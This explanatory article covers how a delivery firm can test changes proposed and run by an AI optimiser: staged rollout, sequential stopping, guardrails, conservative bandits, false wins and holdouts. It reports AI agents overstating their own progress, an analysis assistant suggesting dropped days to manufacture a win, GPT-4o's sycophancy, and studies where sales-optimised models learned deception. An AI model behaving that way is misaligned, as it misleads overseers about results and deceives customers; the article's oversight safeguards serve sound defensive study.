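These methods shorten a well-designed test but raise the risk of a false conclusion from a flawed one. When the simulated effects of one window leaked heavily into the next, the measured effect had the wrong sign, and this wrong result was statistically significant 38% of the time with the most efficient method, compared with 11% with the plain analysis. Tests with few areas also understate uncertainty. With ten or fewer, intervals that should have contained the true effect 95% of the time did so only about 82% of the time.

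Switchbacks also can't measure a rule's effect on couriers over months. DoorDash points out that couriers keep moving between the two rules, so nobody can tell whether either rule helps them learn or makes them quit.

Orders can cluster by customer as well as by courier, because one person's orders tend to resemble each other. In a fee test, the firm would assign fees by customer rather than by order, so that a regular doesn't see a new fee every evening. At Apple, Zhou and colleagues found that allowing for repeated visits by the same users turned a planned one-week test into a four-week one.

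### Raising the share in stages

Ramp-up, which releases a change to more users in stages, limits how many people a broken change affects. Spotify automates it, raising each release from 1% of users to everyone as long as guardrail metrics hold. But teams can easily end up following the stages out of habit. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018) found in *SQR* that LinkedIn's experiments went through four stages on average and spent about six days at each stage, regardless of how many users it included.

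Xu and colleagues separate the stages by purpose. The early stages are for catching serious faults, and the team should leave them as soon as the risk looks small, without waiting for a statistically significant result. The measuring stage comes next. It uses the share of customers that gives the most precise answer and lasts at least a week, so that the data cover every day of the week and don't come mainly from the heaviest users. After that, extra stages make sense only to check that the service can carry the load, or to keep a few people on the old version for a month or more to see whether the effect lasts.

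A small, long test isn't necessarily less harmful than a large, short one. Xu and colleagues describe a change that cuts revenue by 1%. Testing it on 10% of users for two weeks loses more money than testing it on 50% for two days, and still doesn't reveal the loss. For the delivery firm, a two-week test at 1% applies the new rule to 5,600 orders. If the rule raises the share of late orders by one percentage point, 56 more orders arrive late, and the firm probably still can't detect the increase.

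The firm can size each stage by the harm it would tolerate. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) proposes choosing the size of the next stage so that the chance of excessive harm stays below a threshold. Suppose the first 400 treated orders show no rise in lateness. Ignoring clustering, there is still a 5% chance that the true rise exceeds 3.5 points. At 5% of traffic, a rise of 3.5 points would mean 70 extra late orders a day. If the firm would accept 100 extra late orders a day, it can expand the test to 5% of traffic.

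*Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023) spreads a fixed risk budget over all the stages. In its simulations, holding back some of the budget at first led to a faster ramp-up, because some was left when a change that had started badly began to help. This approach would suit a pairing rule that couriers need a few days to get used to, provided the early problems stay within the firm's limits.

### Why looking early causes false alarms

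The 5% false-alarm rate applies only if the firm reads the result once, at the planned end. If the firm checks every evening and stops the first time the result looks significant, each check is another chance for a rule with no effect to look good or bad.

Johari, Pekelis and Walsh calculate in *Always Valid Inference* (2015) that constantly checking results more than doubles the false-alarm rate by 10,000 observations. Someone who never stopped checking would be certain to get a false alarm eventually. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports a simulated survey in which nothing had any effect and the analysis was rerun after every ten respondents. Ordinary tests produced far too many false alarms, while tests designed for constant checking kept the false-alarm rate below 5%.

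At each check, these always-valid tests calculate how probable the results so far would be under a range of possible effects, average those probabilities, and divide the average by the probability of the same results if the change had no effect. The test ends when this ratio reaches 20. If the change does nothing, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often anyone checks.

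In exchange, the test demands stronger evidence, especially in the first days. For the three-week switchback test, with an always-valid test tuned to effects of about one point, the thresholds are roughly these:

| Days at 5% of orders | Measured rise that counts if the firm looks only on that day | Measured rise that counts if it checks all the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 points | 7.9 points |
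| 2 | 2.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 7 | 1.2 points | 2.0 points |
| 14 | 0.9 points | 1.3 points |
| 21 | 0.7 points | 1.1 points |

According to Spotify's *Experimentation RFP*, setting the dates for checking a test's results in advance adds only a few percent to the largest sample the test might need, while always-valid tests can require 50% more.

*Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues, 2026) tested planned daily looks on about 2,000 past experiments at Meta. From the fifth day, the software estimated each test's chance of succeeding if it ran to the end, launched the change if that chance was high and abandoned it if it was low. The average test took 8 days instead of 14. The paper argues that always-valid tests are too cautious for a company with a deadline, because they reserve part of their false-alarm allowance for looks that will never happen.

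The calculation holds only if the team follows the stopping rule. If a team continues a test it should have abandoned, a lucky week may later push the result over the launch threshold, adding false wins that the calculation didn't account for. Perini and colleagues therefore propose having an automated agent carry out the stopping rule and wait only when a pre-specified data-quality check fails.

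### Different rules for harm and success

Waiting does more harm when a test is hurting people than when it's going well, so the firm needs two stopping rules. Spotify recommends checking constantly for deterioration but reading the primary metric only once, at the end. In the pairing test, if the rule is making dinners late on Friday evening, the program shouldn't wait for a check scheduled for Monday. If the rule seems to be saving money on the third day, the firm should keep the test running, because early gains tend to be exaggerated and the test hasn't yet covered a weekend.

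Under the permission, the optimiser must stop a test that "breaks a guardrail", but the firm has to define that phrase more precisely. On a one-day stage at 1%, a harmless rule will show a rise of more than one point about a third of the time by chance. If the program instead stops the test when the always-valid result shows a rise, a harmless rule has at most a 5% chance of being stopped over the whole three weeks. A rule that adds five points would typically run for about two days before being stopped, and one that adds two points for about a week. The two-point rule would make about 280 extra dinners late in that time, compared with 840 over the full three weeks.

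Spotify's *What is an Auto-Rollback?* suggests a stricter threshold for automatic reversals than for alerts to people, such as 1% instead of 5%, to reduce false alarms. The firm can reserve the stricter threshold for minor metrics, because catching late dinners sooner is worth an occasional needless stop.

An average can also hide harm to some customers. If paired orders arrive five minutes sooner for customers near the restaurant and five minutes later for those at the second stop, the average delivery time stays the same. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes Netflix's system for releasing software, which continuously compares the whole spread of outcomes and stops bad releases automatically. The delivery firm should likewise monitor its slowest deliveries.

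A rule doesn't pass just because its test ends without an alarm. Spotify's decision rule, in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), also requires that no metric is significantly worse and that no check has found a fault in the experiment itself. As Alcain and colleagues would object, "not significantly worse" is still a weak standard for safety. The firm needs to be almost certain that the true rise doesn't exceed a set limit.

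At 12 euros per late order, a rise of 1.5 points costs 7,200 euros a day, exactly what pairing is expected to save. The firm can therefore require the measured rise plus its margin of error to be below 1.5 points. After three weeks the margin is about 0.6 of a point, so the measured rise has to be below 0.9, which also satisfies the one-point guardrail. If the true rise is 0.6 points, as the offline records suggest, the rule has about an 80% chance of passing. If it is 1.5, the chance is 5%. (If the firm insisted on proof that the rise is below one point, a rule with a true rise of 0.6 would fail about 70% of the time after three weeks. To give it the same 80% chance of passing, the test would have to run for over three months.)

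### Keeping the running total above a floor

Some optimisers don't keep the groups fixed. A bandit algorithm gradually sends more orders to whichever version is doing better, and early on it may try bad versions quite freely. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to use one on its website but can't afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any point. Their algorithm has to satisfy this constraint:

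X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₜ ≥ (1 − α) × (B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₜ), for every t

X is what each decision earned, B is what the old version would have earned, and α is the share the company is willing to lose. The old version earns more than the floor requires, so each use of it adds the difference to a budget. The algorithm tries something new only if the budget would stay above zero under a pessimistic estimate.

For the delivery firm, each on-time order counts as 1 and each late one as 0, and α is 1%. The old rule delivers 90% of orders on time, so the floor is 89.1%. Over 10,000 orders, the old rule therefore produces 90 more on-time deliveries than the floor requires. The algorithm can use this surplus to try a worse rule without breaking the constraint.

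The constraint protects only the total, not individual customers. All 90 late dinners could go to the same street, or one of them to a diabetic customer who needs it on time. Good service in the past also allows more bad service later. After a year of using only the old rule, the budget would allow more than three days on which every order in the city arrived late. The constraint also doesn't cover whatever the firm leaves out of X, such as couriers' pay.

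*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) closes one of these gaps by requiring the expected result of each decision, not just the running total, to stay above the floor. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses the same constraint. The algorithm can then no longer use earlier gains to offset a terrible day. But an expected result is still an average over all the customers the algorithm can't distinguish, such as those who have taken insulin and those who haven't.

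If the firm uses a bandit for routing, it should give each district its own budget, reset that budget every day, and add limits for individual customers and couriers. For fees and pay, it should keep the assignment probabilities fixed.

### Limits across tests

A cap of 5% per test applies to each test separately, so it does not limit how many tests a customer is in. If the firm runs 100 independent tests in a few years and each includes 5% of customers, the average customer is in five of them. Only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, of customers are in none, and almost 3% are in ten or more. An optimiser that runs forty tests a quarter would complete 100 in under eight months.

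The program that assigns orders should count how many tests each person is in, including those other teams run. The firm might limit a customer to one fee test a year and a courier to one pay test at a time, and cap the income a courier can lose across all tests in a month. Without that cap, three tests that each cost a courier 4% of a week's income would all pass a 5% guardrail.

The program has to apply these caps before it randomly assigns customers to the two groups, so that the caps affect both equally. Even so, frequent customers reach the cap first, so later tests would include mostly people who seldom order, and the firm should check that a result still holds for its regular customers.

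### Exclusions, rollback and compensation

Some people and periods don't belong in a test, such as, for pairing, customers who have opted out, couriers in their first month, and evenings with a storm warning or a cup final. But every exclusion narrows what the firm learns. It has no offline evidence about pairing in the rain, so if it also excludes rainy evenings from the live test, it can't justify using the new rule when it rains.

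The program outside the optimiser enforces the exclusions, the share of orders, the end date and the caps. Răduță and colleagues use the same arrangement for AI systems in insurance, with fixed limits in the software between the model and its tools. The program should also return every order to the old rule if the monitoring figures stop arriving for 15 minutes, because nobody can then see whether the test is doing harm.

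Rollback should be routine. Rydberg reports that Spotify rolls back 42% of its experiments after a guardrail detects a problem. A software change can take seconds to reverse, but a courier already carrying two meals still has to deliver both. Rolling back the pairing rule therefore means making no new pairs, finishing the trips under way and telling waiting customers honestly when their food will arrive. If half the food in a single zone is late and the program returns that zone to the old rule, the firm must still count that zone and window in the treatment group when it analyses the result, because excluding them would remove the worst evenings from its evidence.

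Compensation is awkward because nobody can tell which dinners the test made late. If lateness rises from 10% to 12%, ten of every twelve late customers in the treatment group would have had a late dinner anyway. The simplest solution is to pay all twelve. On top of the usual refund, the firm could give each a credit of 8 euros, its own estimate of the harm the refund doesn't cover. It should send the credits after it has finished measuring repeat orders, since people with 8 euros to spend are more likely to order again.

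The firm can give couriers the money a test saves, divided according to how many treated orders each carried. At 0.18 euros an order, a three-week test at 5% of orders saves only about 7,600 euros. Couriers who know about the payment may accept paired trips a little more readily than they would after a launch.

### A test plan for two-order trips

The switchback test needs three weeks at 5%, but the standing permission allows only 14 days. It therefore falls into the elevated tier, and the head of delivery operations has to approve it individually.

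| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the new pairing rule cut courier cost per order by about 3% without making too much food late? |
| Assignment | The city has 100 zones and eight 90-minute windows a day. Each day the program picks one window in each of 80 zones, never in neighbouring zones at the same time, and tosses a coin for each |
| Stages | One day at about 1% of orders to catch gross faults, then 21 days at 5% |
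| Exposure cap | 42,400 treated orders, and at most one treated window per zone per day |
| Excluded | Customers who have opted out, couriers in their first month, storm warnings and cup finals. Ordinary rain stays in |
| Notice | General notice to customers. Couriers get notice and their representatives comment before the start |
| Stop for harm | The program stops the test when the always-valid result shows a rise in lateness, when more than 2% of couriers lose over 5% of their usual weekly income, or when monitoring data fails for 15 minutes |
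| Local stop | A zone returns to the old rule at once if more than 40% of its orders in a window are late |
| Stop by a person | The senior dispatcher on duty, at any time and without giving a reason |
| Stop for success | None. The firm reads the saving once, after day 22 |
| Conditions for adoption | The saving is statistically significant, the rise in lateness plus its margin of error is below 1.5 points, and the measured rise in the outlying districts together is at most three points |
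| Rollback | No new pairs, trips under way continue, and customers get new arrival times. Staff rehearse this before day 1 |
| Compensation | A credit of 8 euros for each late treated order, and the saving goes back to couriers |
| Decision | The head of delivery operations, who also decides about any restart |

The one-window rule means every treated window follows a period under the old rule, and no control zone borders a treated one. This greatly reduces leakage between the groups, though couriers who ride across the city will still cause some.

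If lateness rises by the expected 0.6 points, the test makes about 250 extra dinners late. The credits cost about 36,000 euros, and the firm gives up about 150,000 euros in savings while it waits. Because waiting is the largest cost, the firm should first try predicting lateness from weather and time of day on last year's records. If that removes half the variance, the firm can shorten the test to 11 days, which is within the standing permission, and expose half as many people.

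Treated zones make up only a twentieth of the city, so the plan can't show what happens when pairing is common everywhere. If the rule passes, the firm should extend it to a quarter of the zones and then to half, with a week at each stage and the same stopping rule for harm. It should then keep the same 5% of zones on the old rule for at least two months to see whether couriers under the new rule start to leave.

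## Judging the results when the AI system ran the test

After day 22, the optimiser reports that two-order trips have passed their test and recommends adopting them. The head of delivery operations has to decide whether to believe the report. Any test can be misleading, but there is more reason for doubt here because the same system proposed the change, ran the test and wrote the report.

### The system's own verdict

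In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026), an AI agent edited a website's sign-up pages in rounds. After each round, a program simulated visitors and counted how many signed up. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but sign-ups stayed level or fell in 56% of them.

When the agent alone decided whether to keep a change, average sign-ups rose from 33 to 95 and then fell to 77, because it kept making plausible additions, such as testimonials, that reduced sign-ups. A second, stronger model that read the pages and the changes did better, but 44% of the changes it accepted made things worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. When a change was kept only if sign-ups rose, the average ended at 113.

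This was a small pilot, with three runs of each arrangement and visitors whose reactions the researchers had programmed, so the percentages mean little outside it. But the models made errors because nothing they could read contained the answer, and that problem applies more widely. When Park and Choi set a task whose success was visible on the page, the second model accepted no useless changes.

The evidence on whether two-order trips save money is in the delivery records, so separate software should calculate the result from them rather than from the optimiser's report. Asking a second AI system to review that report is no substitute, because it would have only the optimiser's account to work from.

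### Leaving out the bad days

Daley and colleagues found that in a number of sessions ABTest Agent, Meta's assistant for interpreting test results, suggested ways to make a disappointing test look successful, such as removing the data from unfavourable days. The experimenters wanted a positive result, and some explicitly asked for a period or an exclusion that would make their result significant. The agent occasionally provided one.

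Statisticians call it p-hacking when someone tries different time windows or groups of customers until one shows a win. People did this long before AI, but each try took an analyst hours, which limited how many anyone made. An AI agent can do it in seconds, and every extra try is another chance of a false win, meaning a change that appears to help but doesn't.

Dropping even a few days can badly distort the result. Suppose a pairing rule saves nothing, and somebody removes the three least favourable of the 21 days in the main stage of the test. On average, the rule will then appear to save about 4 cents an order, or 1,600 euros a day, and the chance of a false win rises from 2.5% to about 17%. There will usually be a reason for leaving those days out, such as a storm or a fault at a restaurant chain. Even if the reason is true, the result is biased, because nobody looks for reasons to leave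 out the favourable days.

Meta's agent works under a rule that stops the language model from inventing figures. The model chooses which procedures to run, but ordinary code computes every number. The software blocks any report that has an empty section or a table it can't trace to that code's output. This doesn't prevent p-hacking, because the code will correctly compute the average of 18 carefully chosen days.

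The firm has to fix the analysis in advance. The test plan already names the metrics, the length and the excluded evenings. The firm should store the plan and the analysis program in the register, which the optimiser can't edit. The program should run automatically after day 22, so that the first result anyone sees is the planned one. The manager can also check the order count by hand. Twenty-one days with 2,000 treated orders a day make 42,000 orders, so if the report covers only 36,000, somebody has dropped three days.

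Meta also audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time windows, exclusions added afterwards, and running tests extended after someone had seen the results. Meta allows free exploration when the purpose is to find a fault. In one case the agent took ten minutes to discover that a metric was counting some events twice, which would otherwise have taken about a day. But launch decisions should rest on the criteria the team fixed beforehand. If the delivery firm's optimiser finds that pairing did especially well on Sundays, that result is an idea for the next test.

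Daley and colleagues give another reason to enforce such rules in software. Their agent loads its instructions selectively, and no warning appears if it never loads one of them.

### How many of the wins are false

Even tests run honestly produce false wins. With the usual significance threshold, 5% of useless changes show a significant effect. Half of those effects look helpful, so 2.5% of useless changes appear to win. Suppose the optimiser tests 100 changes, of which 10 help and 90 do nothing, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. On average, 8 real improvements and 2.25 useless changes will win, so more than a fifth of the wins will be false.

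| Changes that truly help, out of 100 | Chance of detecting each | Real wins | False wins | Share of wins that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 80% | 24.0 | 1.75 | 7% |
| 10 | 80% | 8.0 | 2.25 | 22% |
| 10 | 30% | 3.0 | 2.25 | 43% |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 2.45 | 60% |

The false-win rate per test is the same in every row, but the quality of the ideas and the size of the tests differ. An optimiser that runs more tests doesn't make its wins less believable if the additional ideas are as good as the earlier ones. But if it keeps going after using up its good ideas, or splits the same number of orders among more, smaller tests, its wins become less believable, even though each report looks as convincing as before. YouTube's agents run roughly 100 experiments a week, and at that pace the second row would mean about two false wins every week.

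The manager needs to know how many tests the optimiser ran, including those it lost. If it won only three of its last 100, 100 useless changes would have produced about as many wins by chance.

Testing each winner again on new orders removes nearly all the false wins. In the second row, an average of 6.4 of the 8 real improvements would win again, but only 0.06 false ones would. However, this doubles the testing for each winner, and the firm would wrongly drop one or two good changes.

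If repeating every winning test would take too long, the firm can apply a stricter standard to a whole batch of results. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, ranks them by p-value, the chance of a result at least that good if the change did nothing. In a batch of 100 tests, the strongest result needs a p-value of 0.05% or less, the second 0.1% and the tenth 0.5%. The firm finds the lowest-ranked result that meets the limit for its rank, then accepts that result and every one ranked above it. On average, at most 5% of the accepted changes will be false wins. The procedure needs a complete batch, so it suits a quarterly review better than decisions on individual tests as they finish.

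### Why the best version looks better than it is

An optimiser often tests several versions of an idea and recommends the one with the best result. That result probably reflects luck as well as merit. Suppose five pairing rules each truly save 0.10 euros an order, and each test has a typical error of 0.08 euros. On average, the best of the five will appear to save 0.19 euros. At 40,000 orders a day, the firm would budget for daily savings of 7,600 euros and get 4,000.

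A fresh test of the winner against the old rule doesn't have this bias, because the firm chose the winner before the new orders came in. The firm should use only the new estimate. Averaging it with the old one brings part of the luck back. (If the optimiser picked the winner offline, the first live test already serves as the fresh one.)

*A/B Agent* describes an agent at Kuaishou that went through five rounds of tests in eight days, revising its rule for recommending products in short videos after each round. Every round used 10% of real traffic and a control group of the same size. Kuaishou's experts had spent 14 days and ten rounds on the same task.

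| Version | Length | Change in sales | Range consistent with the data | Guardrail estimates below zero, out of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, round 1 | 1 day | +1.12% | −3.38% to +5.62% | 3 |
| Agent, round 2 | 1 day | +2.57% | +0.20% to +4.93% | 4 |
| Agent, round 3 | 2 days | +2.90% | +0.38% to +5.43% | 1 |
| Agent, round 4 | 2 days | +3.25% | +1.41% to +5.10% | 0 |
| Agent, round 5 | 2 days | +4.83% | +2.38% to +7.27% | 0 |
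| Experts' final version | 14 days of tuning | +2.68% | −0.22% to +5.58% | 2 |

The agent's measured lead over the experts was 2.15 percentage points. The agent's figure has a margin of error of about 2.45 points and the experts' a margin of 2.90, so if the two tests were independent, the difference has a margin of √(2.45² + 2.90²), or about 3.8 points. The true difference could then plausibly lie anywhere from −1.6 to +5.9 points, so the experts' version may be the better one.

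The data also don't establish that round five beat the earlier rounds. If all five versions had the same effect, a gain of about 3.2%, chance would produce differences at least this large more than half the time. But the estimates rose in every round, and equally good versions would come out in that order only once or twice in a hundred tries. So the agent may well have been learning, but 4.83% is probably too high. It comes from the last and best round, and *A/B Agent* repeats it as the overall result instead of giving one from a new test.

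Kuaishou could settle the matter by running the two final versions side by side for two weeks, with 10% of traffic each. That would cut the margin of error on the difference to about 0.9 of a point. The test would also include weekends and give some customers time to return what they had bought. Returns matter because the number of orders rose by only about 1% in round five, so most of the gain came from a higher value per order.

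### Trading guardrails for gains

In round two, all four guardrail estimates were negative. The largest was a 1.14% fall in sales from live-streamed video. None was statistically significant, so the agent had neither shown harm nor ruled it out. The data were consistent with a fall of up to 2.5% in live-stream sales. In round five, all four estimates were positive, but none was significant, so the same caution applies.

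To decide which version to build on, the agent gives each one a score:

score = Σ (weight × change in each core metric) − λ × Σ (weight × fall in each guardrail metric)

The number λ sets how heavily guardrail losses count. Under this formula, a large enough gain can make up for any loss, however high λ is set. Suppose the delivery firm gave a rule one point for each per cent saved and took off one point for each percentage point of extra lateness. A rule that saved 6% and made an extra 4% of all orders late would score 2. A rule that saved 1.5% and made no extra orders late would score only 1.5. The optimiser would pick the first rule, even though it adds far more lateness than the firm allows.

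The agent also multiplies each measured change by a confidence weight between 0 and 1. This sensibly stops it from reacting to noise when a change looks like a gain, but it is unsafe for harm, since early evidence of harm is nearly always uncertain and so counts for less. The firm should judge guardrails by the pessimistic end of each estimate's range and rank only the versions that pass. *A/B Agent* treats guardrails as strict limits when it screens ideas before a test, and a breach can end the search. It would be safer to apply the same limits before scoring the live results.

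### When the test measures the wrong thing

A large, honestly run and properly analysed test can still lead a firm to adopt a bad change. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update had done well in offline tests, and the small group of users in the A/B test had liked it. But the model had become sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

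OpenAI suspects that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, helped make the model too ready to agree with people. The A/B test also counted those ratings, so it confirmed that users liked the kind of answers training had pushed the model to give. A bigger sample would have made OpenAI more confident in the result without fixing this problem.

Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, so it had to weigh a few people's impressions against good metrics, and it launched the update. It has since committed to blocking launches on such impressions even when A/B tests look good. This will sometimes stop a harmless update, but the testers had noticed something that none of the metrics covered.

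The delivery firm could make the same mistake with two-order trips. Its metrics cover cost, lateness and couriers' weekly income, but not whether the second meal goes cold while the courier climbs the stairs to deliver the first. Before adopting the rule, the manager should read a sample of complaints, ride along on a few trips and ask the courier representatives what has changed. If the manager finds a serious problem that the metrics miss, the firm should hold the launch and find a way to measure it.

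OpenAI's update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. An optimiser that adopts one winning change after another builds up the same kind of combination.

### When misleading people wins the test

Nobody at OpenAI set out to make the model flatter people. Several experiments suggest that models can similarly learn to mislead people, without anyone intending it, if doing so increases sales.

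In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write sales pitches for electronic goods, then trained them on the pitches that simulated customers chose in paired comparisons. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60% in one model. El and Zou correctly report this as a 14% increase, but it amounts to about three more misleading pitches in a thousand. In the other model, the share rose from 0.91% to as much as 1.43%. The effects on social media posts were larger but inconsistent. False claims nearly tripled in one model, to 4.8% of posts, and became less common in the other.

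Training for profit had a clearer effect in simulated haggling. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, rewarded a small model for the money it made. The trained model got better deals, and an AI judge rated it less honest. In one version, it pushed the average price above what the item was worth to the buyer, so buyers typically lost money by agreeing. The study trained only one small model, so larger ones may respond differently.

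An optimiser can become more deceptive without being retrained. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) let AI agents compete for simulated contracts, review how a session had gone and rewrite their own instructions. GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns that contained a deceptive claim rose from 64% to 78%, although nobody had told it to deceive. These agents deceived often from the start, so the study is poor evidence of how often a deployed system would. But an optimiser that revises its proposals after each live test learns in much the same way.

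Other evidence is more reassuring. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) put 18 models in the role of customer-service agents whose company would gain by denying customers what it owed them. It first checked that each model knew what the customer was entitled to. On average, the models made false claims in about a quarter of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 hardly ever did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did in about half. Further training that favoured the company didn't significantly increase the lying, and training for honesty reduced it.

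The choice of model matters, and so does what its developers train it to do besides sell. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a sales agent trained on millions of commercial conversations and on examples of what it must not claim or offer. Human auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of its messages, compared with 0.56% for a general-purpose model in the same job. A version trained without those examples scored slightly higher on a sales benchmark (7.13 out of 10 instead of 7.01), but its success rate on tasks that required following shop policy fell from 73% to 58%. An optimiser that selected only for sales would have chosen that version. Tannenbaum runs the company that sells the agent, so these figures need independent confirmation.

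Most of these experiments used simulated customers, and their results differ on how often optimisation leads to deception. They still point to a weakness in any test that measures only sales, because a version can win by making a false statement that increases sales. Comparing error rates between the groups won't help much, since the firm would need, by the formula for test size, about 35,000 messages in each group to detect a rise from 2.28% to 2.60%.

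Checking each statement against the facts is easier. Under the standing permission, the optimiser can't write messages or alter arrival times. If the firm later allows either, a program should compare every price and arrival time with the firm's own records before a customer sees it. People who don't know which version they are reading should check a sample of the other statements. Any false claim that the optimiser introduced should count against the change, however much the change increased sales.

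### Harm that comes after the test

A three-week test will miss effects that take months to appear. A customer who gets two cold dinners in March may still order in April and be gone by June, and couriers who dislike a rule may need months to find other work. OpenAI first explained the GPT-4o episode by saying that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025).

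To find delayed harm, the firm needs a holdout group, a randomly chosen share of customers or areas that stays on the old version after everyone else has moved to the new one. Tannenbaum's trial of the sales agent had such a group from the start. It covered 100 websites from May to September 2026, and on most of them a fifth of visitors never saw an agent. Each visitor stayed in the same group for up to 153 days. The analysis estimated the effect separately for each week, because a gain that shrinks from week to week may be due only to novelty. It also subtracted refunds and cancellations up to 30 days after the trial ended.

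Revenue per visitor rose by 10.0%, with a range from 5.1% to 14.9%. To pass, the agent also had to show that any rise in returned orders was smaller than half a percentage point. The design is a good model for the delivery firm, but nobody registered the study in advance or reviewed the statistics independently. In the comparison with human sales staff, the plan allows the agent to fall short by up to 10%, while the results refer to a limit of 7%. The agent passed under either limit, but an outside register would have shown which limit was set first.

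The holdout can be quite informative for a change that the firm can assign by customer, such as a lower delivery fee. Suppose the firm has 280,000 customers and keeps 5% of them, or 14,000, on the old fee. If 80% of customers normally still order three months later, the comparison can detect a difference of about one percentage point, or 2,800 people across the whole customer base. The holdout is much less informative for two-order trips, because it consists of only five whole zones and couriers ride in and out of them. One popular restaurant closing could change the results. The firm should compare each zone with its own past and expect to detect only large effects.

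A holdout also costs money. If pairing saves 0.18 euros an order, keeping 5% of orders on the old rule for two months gives up about 21,600 euros. People in the holdout also miss any real improvement, so the firm should set an end date and move everyone over sooner if the new version is clearly better for them.

The firm can also check the optimiser's whole record by keeping one group, the holdout, out of all its changes for several months. Suppose the optimiser has reported ten wins, each worth 1% of courier costs, but costs are only 6% lower than in the holdout. The missing four points come from false wins, lucky estimates, gains that faded, and changes that don't work well together. The holdout can't separate these causes, but the manager now knows to expect roughly 0.6% from the next reported 1%. Audit experiments similarly check the changes that the firm shipped on offline evidence.

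### Adopting, repeating or rejecting a change

Suppose the test of two-order trips shows a saving of 0.15 euros an order, with a margin of 0.07. The saving is more than four times its typical error, so a false win is very unlikely. The late rate has risen by 0.7 percentage points, with a margin of 0.6, so the pessimistic figure is 1.3, below the limit of 1.5. The optimiser's report will probably lead with a saving of 6,000 euros a day. At 12 euros per late order, the extra delays cost 3,360 euros a day, so the net saving is about 2,600. If the outlying districts and couriers' incomes are also within their limits, the rule passes and the firm can extend it to a quarter of the zones.

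The manager can use the same checks for any change.

Adopt the change if all of these hold:

1. Separate software ran the planned analysis on every day and order that the plan included, and the groups have the intended proportions.
2. The gain is significant on the primary metric that the firm named in advance, and it is still worth having after the firm subtracts the costs to customers and couriers.
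3. The pessimistic end of the range is within the limit for every guardrail, including those for the worst-affected district and for couriers' incomes.
4. The estimate comes from orders that nobody used to choose this version.
5. Dispatchers, support staff and couriers haven't reported a serious problem that the metrics miss.
6. A holdout group is in place, with a date for reading its results.

Repeat the test on new orders if:

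1. The change was the best of several live versions, or its gain appeared only in a metric, period or district that somebody examined afterwards.
2. Somebody dropped days, extended the test after seeing the results, or found a fault in the data.
3. The gain looks real, but the test was too small to rule out harm. The larger test has to be acceptable to run on people, given what the firm now suspects.

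Reject the change if:

1. It breaks a guardrail, however large the gain.
2. The gain depends on a false statement, or on customers or couriers failing to notice something.
3. The repeat doesn't confirm the gain. The firm should allow only one repeat, because a useless change that gets ten tries has a 22% chance of winning at least once.
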